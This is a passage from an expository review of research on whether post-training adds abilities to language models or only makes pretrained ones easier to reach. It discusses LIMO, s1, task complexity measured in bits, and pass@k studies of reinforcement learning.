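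Fine-tuning can add facts. The base model's score on the direct questions rose from 8% to 65% after it trained on those same questions. This refutes the claim as Raghavendra and colleagues phrase it, that a model's knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining. LIMA said "almost entirely", and was describing the effect of ordinary alignment data, not of examples written to teach the news. Another result favors the knowledge claim. Before either model had seen any news, the tuned model answered 32% of the direct questions correctly and the base model 8%, though the tuning data contained nothing recent. The base model presumably had the background to guess some of these answers but didn't use it.

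### Eight hundred solutions to hard problems

A few months later, small datasets produced much better results in mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed that a few hundred well-chosen solutions can bring out advanced reasoning in a model that has learned enough mathematics in pretraining. The name refers to LIMA, and Pengfei Liu co-wrote both papers.

LIMO's main tests were the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students, and MATH500, which has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. The first version of LIMO learned from 817 solutions and scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH500. In July 2025, the team released a new version that used 800 solutions. They compared it with versions of the same model that they had tuned on much larger datasets.

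| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |

The project's online repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), also lists a score of 44.6% for the first version on the 2025 AIME, which had only just taken place. That is lower than its score on the 2024 AIME but was still strong for the time.

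However, LIMO started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant that Alibaba had already post-trained, rather than from a base model. That model's pretraining data included better mathematical and programming text than the previous generation's, and it could solve almost four fifths of MATH500 before LIMO's training.

The solutions came from three reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1, a Qwen model trained on R1's output, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. They then had the R1-trained Qwen model try each remaining problem 32 times and kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times. The final set was small, but producing it took a lot of computation and relied on models that could already reason well.

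The team tested how much the starting model mattered by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, from the previous generation, on the same solutions. It scored only 9.2% on AIME, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5%. This supports the knowledge claim, because a weaker model scored low even with the same examples, though the two generations may also have differed in post-training.

The AIME score also kept rising beyond 800 examples, from 57.5% with 400 to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The last increase is equivalent to about two more problems out of 30, so it is fairly weak evidence on whether more than 800 examples help.

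### What the small sets taught

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result from the same starting model, using 1,000 questions with solutions by Google's Gemini. Its model scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, and 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. R1 was still ahead of both s1 and LIMO at the time, with a score of 79.8%.

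Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. The model probably learned to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it had already learned. Solutions that were wrong nearly half the time are unlikely to have taught it enough mathematical facts to explain such a large improvement.

LIMO's method of choosing solutions also suggests that a change of style can change the answer, as in Fei and colleagues' "step by step" example. Ye and colleagues scored solutions for length and for the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Models trained on higher-scoring solutions did better than models trained on lower-scoring ones, though all the solutions were correct and covered the same 500 problems. Length and word choice are features of style, but a model that writes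 "check" and then checks its work may find a mistake.

This helps reconcile LIMO with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, who taught base models to solve school problems in a few short steps and saw them keep improving with thousands of examples. LIMO and s1 taught a capable assistant to reason at much greater length, which it could do with mathematics it already knew.

### When a small set is enough

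The choice of examples mattered a great deal for s1. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000, but training on 1,000 random examples worked much worse. So did training on the 1,000 with the longest reasoning, even though choosing the longest responses had worked well for general assistants in *Long Is More for Alignment*.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyzes mathematically when discarding data helps, using a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two classes of points. A "generator" labels the training points using its own boundary, which may be tilted away from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries, the generator mislabels a share arccos(ρ)/π of the points. It makes no errors when ρ = 1, and it gets a third of the labels wrong when its boundary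 is tilted by 60 degrees (ρ = 0.5). A "pruner" then decides which points to keep. Hard points lie near the pruner's boundary, and easy ones lie far from it.

Dohmatob and colleagues derived a classifier's error for four cases, combining plentiful or scarce data with a strong or weak generator. Keeping only a small set of hard examples was best when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. In the other three cases, keeping all the examples was best.

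They use this to explain why small training sets did well on AIME as a whole but not on its hardest questions. On those questions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.0% without further training, 28.4% after 1,000 examples, 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after a million. Scores generally rose with more examples, but one set of 114,000 gave only 47.9%, so the source of the data mattered too.

The theory fits language models less closely than this suggests. Its classifier has no pretraining, but the superficial alignment hypothesis is mainly about pretraining. Dohmatob and colleagues also treat the base model as the generator, whereas stronger models wrote the solutions for LIMO and s1. As evidence that less data was better for s1, they compare a score of 56.7% with 1,000 examples to 53.3% with 59,000. But the 56.7% includes the benefit of the added "Wait", and the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 50.0%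 without it.

The results on the hardest questions still suggest that a small set works only when the model can already do most of what the task requires. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a review of more than 150 studies and reports. They add that the same problem can be too hard for one model to learn from and too easy for another, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every model.

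A model with a good benchmark score can also have weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't measure. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted models' reasoning on problems they could reliably solve by inserting a passage about a different problem, then let the models continue. On mathematics problems that all 15 models in the study could solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. The first version of LIMO recovered only 29.3% of the time, the lowest rate. A small training set can't be the only cause, because a model trained on 2.84 million examples and then with reinforcement learning recovered only 33.4% of the time.

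Li and Goyal therefore ran a controlled comparison, training a 3-billion-parameter base model on sets of 600, 800, about 8,000 and about 8,800 examples. Checkpoints from the small sets could differ widely in how well they recovered, even when their benchmark scores were similar, though recovery was not always worse than with the larger sets. Checkpoints from the larger sets varied little. LIMA's researchers had chosen their final checkpoint by hand. A developer who tunes on a few hundred examples and looks only at benchmark scores could easily pick a checkpoint that recovers poorly.

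## Does post-training add abilities or make existing ones easier to reach?

Higher scores after post-training can come from new abilities or from better use of old ones. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for the open OLMoE models, favored the second explanation in a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He uses "elicitation" to mean extracting and amplifying useful behaviors already in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine and then keep improving the aerodynamics. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's team raised OLMoE's average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

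Lambert treats the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for this theory, but thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He accepts most of its claim about knowledge but objects that the gains are "far from 'superficial'", since a base model trained on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of tests. He also concedes that post-training can teach new skills. But he finds it hard to tell when a skill is entirely new and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining, which makes his view difficult to refute.

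Two measures make the question more precise. One is how much outside information a model needs to reach a given score, and the other is how many attempts it needs to solve a problem.

### Measuring a task in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

*C*(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

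A program that solved 90% of school word problems by itself would have to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can read the weights of a language model, θ, only has to get the model to do that work. The length of the shortest such program is *C*(*T*, δ | θ). The difference between this length and that of the shortest program without access to the model is the information the model contains about the task.

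In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that there are many complex tasks of practical interest on which a short program can reach a high score once it has access to a pretrained model. Earlier researchers had defended the hypothesis by showing that a few examples, a few changed parameters or a good prompt could be enough. The new definition makes these comparable, because each can be written as a program:

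- For a few examples, the program contains the compressed examples and the code that fine-tunes the model on them.
- For a few changed parameters, it contains the finished values of a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, at up to 16 bits per parameter.
- For a prompt, it contains the compressed prompt and the code that places it before each question.

The team compresses text using the model's predictions. The higher the probability the model assigns to a token, the less space that token takes up, so text that resembles the model's own output adds little to the program's length. Standard Python libraries don't count towards the length.

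On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. Short programs raised these scores greatly.

| Pretrained model | Program length | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 5 million bits (about 625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its highest |
| SmolLM3-3B | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its highest |

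The first result is remarkable because 545 bytes (4,360 bits) is about the length of a short paragraph, and much of it is probably code. The script for the prompting methods takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as the shortest ones generally did, the prompt was only about 650 bits long. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long as this one.

A control experiment strongly supports the knowledge claim. When the team started from Olmo3-7B with random weights, no program they tried got above 1.1% on GSM8K. The mathematical ability therefore came overwhelmingly from pretraining rather than the programs.

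Post-training made high scores reachable with much shorter programs. On post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. But the highest score any of their programs reached with SmolLM3 also rose, from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. Easier access alone doesn't obviously explain that 24-point increase.

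### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer two earlier criticisms. One came from Raghavendra and colleagues, who had expected scores to level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the last few points on a task may require any amount of information, which is why the new definition includes a target score. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and even the longest programs in the study hardly improved on that. This is a fair answer, since slow gains near the maximum don't show that the first 70% was hard to reach. Including a target score also makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a supporter can always choose a lower one.

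The other reply is to Chen and colleagues, who counted as superficial only what a retrained output layer could reproduce. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried that method on Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a single layer can do.

They are right that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. But Chen and colleagues asked whether tuning changes how the model processes a problem. A prompt of a few hundred bits can change the processing in every layer, so it can be superficial when measured in bits without being superficial in Chen and colleagues' sense.

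### What the bit counts leave open

No procedure can compute task complexity in general, so every program length in the study is only an upper bound, and some may be far too high. SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes, so the 6.2-gigabyte program probably stores a full set of retrained weights. The training data takes up only about 3.75 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training could, in principle, be more than a thousand times shorter.

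The method also does not count the effort of finding the program. The team trained its adapters on 395,000 mathematics examples, but counted only the finished adapters. A developer who tested a million prompts and kept the best one would likewise count only that prompt. A short program therefore shows that little information was missing, but not that adapting the model took little effort.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. They also can't measure how complex a task is without a model, so they assume that their tasks are complex. The data for both models included the training sets of GSM8K and of the study's main instruction-following test, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain why the post-trained models needed so little help. They tested two other tasks to check.

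The restated hypothesis keeps LIMA's idea that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, but replaces a small number of examples with a small number of bits. It also drops the claim that alignment mainly teaches style, since a short program may change how a model reasons as well as how it writes. Such a program can even add knowledge. Descriptions of 100 recent news events would fit into a few kilobytes, and a model with those in its prompt could answer questions about them. By this definition the adaptation would be superficial, although none of the facts came from pretraining. The new version is clearer and easier to test, but LIMA made a more specific claim about what alignment teaches.

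### Counting attempts

The second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Researchers use it mostly to study reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If the trained model solves more problems in one attempt but the base model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, the training may only have made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

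Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and started much of the current dispute, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Du, Tang and colleagues gave a small example of it in September 2026 in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then let the earlier version of the model try each problem 64 times.

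If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The last row applies this formula as if all 29 problems were equally hard.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the untrained model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Expected if all were equally hard | 23.5% | 66% | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

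The untrained model could solve all of these problems, most of them within a few attempts. The real figures rise more slowly than the formula predicts because some problems were much harder for the model than others. This is good evidence that training made existing abilities easier to reach for these 29 problems, but the sample is small and contains only school exercises.

In the same study, much of the early gain came from better formatting. A different small Qwen model's score for answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while its score for correctness alone changed much less. Strengthening a few formatting signals inside the untrained model reproduced most of this improvement. After a further 2,000 training steps, however, the score for correctness alone rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting improved first and reasoning more slowly, as in Raghavendra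 and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter base model on only eight short sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The final model solved 69.3% of GSM8K within two attempts, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 60.7% when the fine-tuning used thousands of correct worked solutions instead. Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have helped by showing it how to lay out an answer. This supports LIMA's view of fine-tuning, at least for one small model, but it doesn't settle whether the later reinforcement learning added an ability or made an existing one easier to reach.

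### Why many attempts can flatter a base model

When *k* is large, pass@k gives a model credit for problems it rarely solves. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Counting that problem as within the model's ability makes sense if a program can check all the answers and pick out a correct one, but much less sense if a user sees one answer and can't tell whether it is correct.

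Some successes may also be luck, because most of these studies check only the final answer. Answers to AIME problems, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. A model's guesses are usually better than random, since it can often rule out most of the range without solving the problem.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 2%. Whether an ability looks new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researcher allows.

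### Evidence for new abilities

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from experiments that controlled all of the model's training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained very small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

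On problems as long as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the score when the model had one attempt, but not when it had 128. On longer problems, it could also raise the score with 128 attempts, by up to 42 percentage points. This worked best when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, a range the researchers call the edge of the model's competence, where the base model still succeeded occasionally. They think this explains much of the dispute, because studies that found no new abilities had mostly used standard mathematics and coding tests, which pretraining already covers well.

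Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often the model had seen simple problems in a particular setting. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting when these problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, but succeeded when they made up 1%. The model needed some relevant knowledge from pretraining, though surprisingly little.

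Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation of how models become able to solve longer problems. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%, even though none of the steps is new to the model.

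Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial puzzles, including a simplified Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube. They trained models only on single steps, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, it became able to solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on these was 60%. They count this as a new ability but accept that the training may not have added knowledge.

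Their own example shows how much depends on the definition. A model with a 0.24% chance of success would probably fail 128 times in a row, but would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the definition allows enough attempts, the model could do the task all along. The change is still enormous in practice, and "superficial" seems the wrong word for it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty learning from the hardest problems because it compares attempts at the same problem. In a common method, each attempt's learning signal is its reward minus the average for all attempts at that problem, divided by the spread of those rewards. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

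Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limitation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every time, 226 became solvable.

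Because of the teacher's solutions, the gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt and none of the 2024 AIME problems. Something other than weak mathematical ability, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered its scores, and part of the gain may have come from overcoming that.

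The evidence for agents, models that can use tools such as a search engine, is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 questions, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues take this as real expansion, but a difference of five to one could easily be chance. In mathematics, three problems changed in each direction while the total stayed at 84.

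Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same training questions lowered the total to 73. The comparison between the two training methods is more convincing, since the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model could not and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Even so, Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, meaning that the training made the model favor the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

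### A few decisive tokens

In an October 2026 study, Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined where in an answer the gains from reinforcement learning arise. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its most likely next token with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning whenever the two differed. They made this replacement at about 4% of positions.

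| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the single-attempt gain. Like Fei and colleagues' experiment with a small helper model, this result supports the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, because the base model generated the other 96% of each solution. But a small share of the tokens can have a large effect on the answer, a caveat that also applies to Lin and colleagues' token count.

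The useful tokens were also hard to imitate with a simple rule. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Making it write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check, cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. In the solutions the team examined most closely, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. The trained model had apparently learned more than a general writing style; it had learned which word to choose at a particular point in a particular problem.

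At 256 attempts, the base model had caught up with the trained one, as in Yang Yue and colleagues' study. Combining the two models worked better than using the trained model alone, probably because the combination kept more of the base model's variety while using some of the trained model's choices. Its lead over the base model was less certain. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggests, and a tie after many attempts does not show that reinforcement learning added nothing useful.
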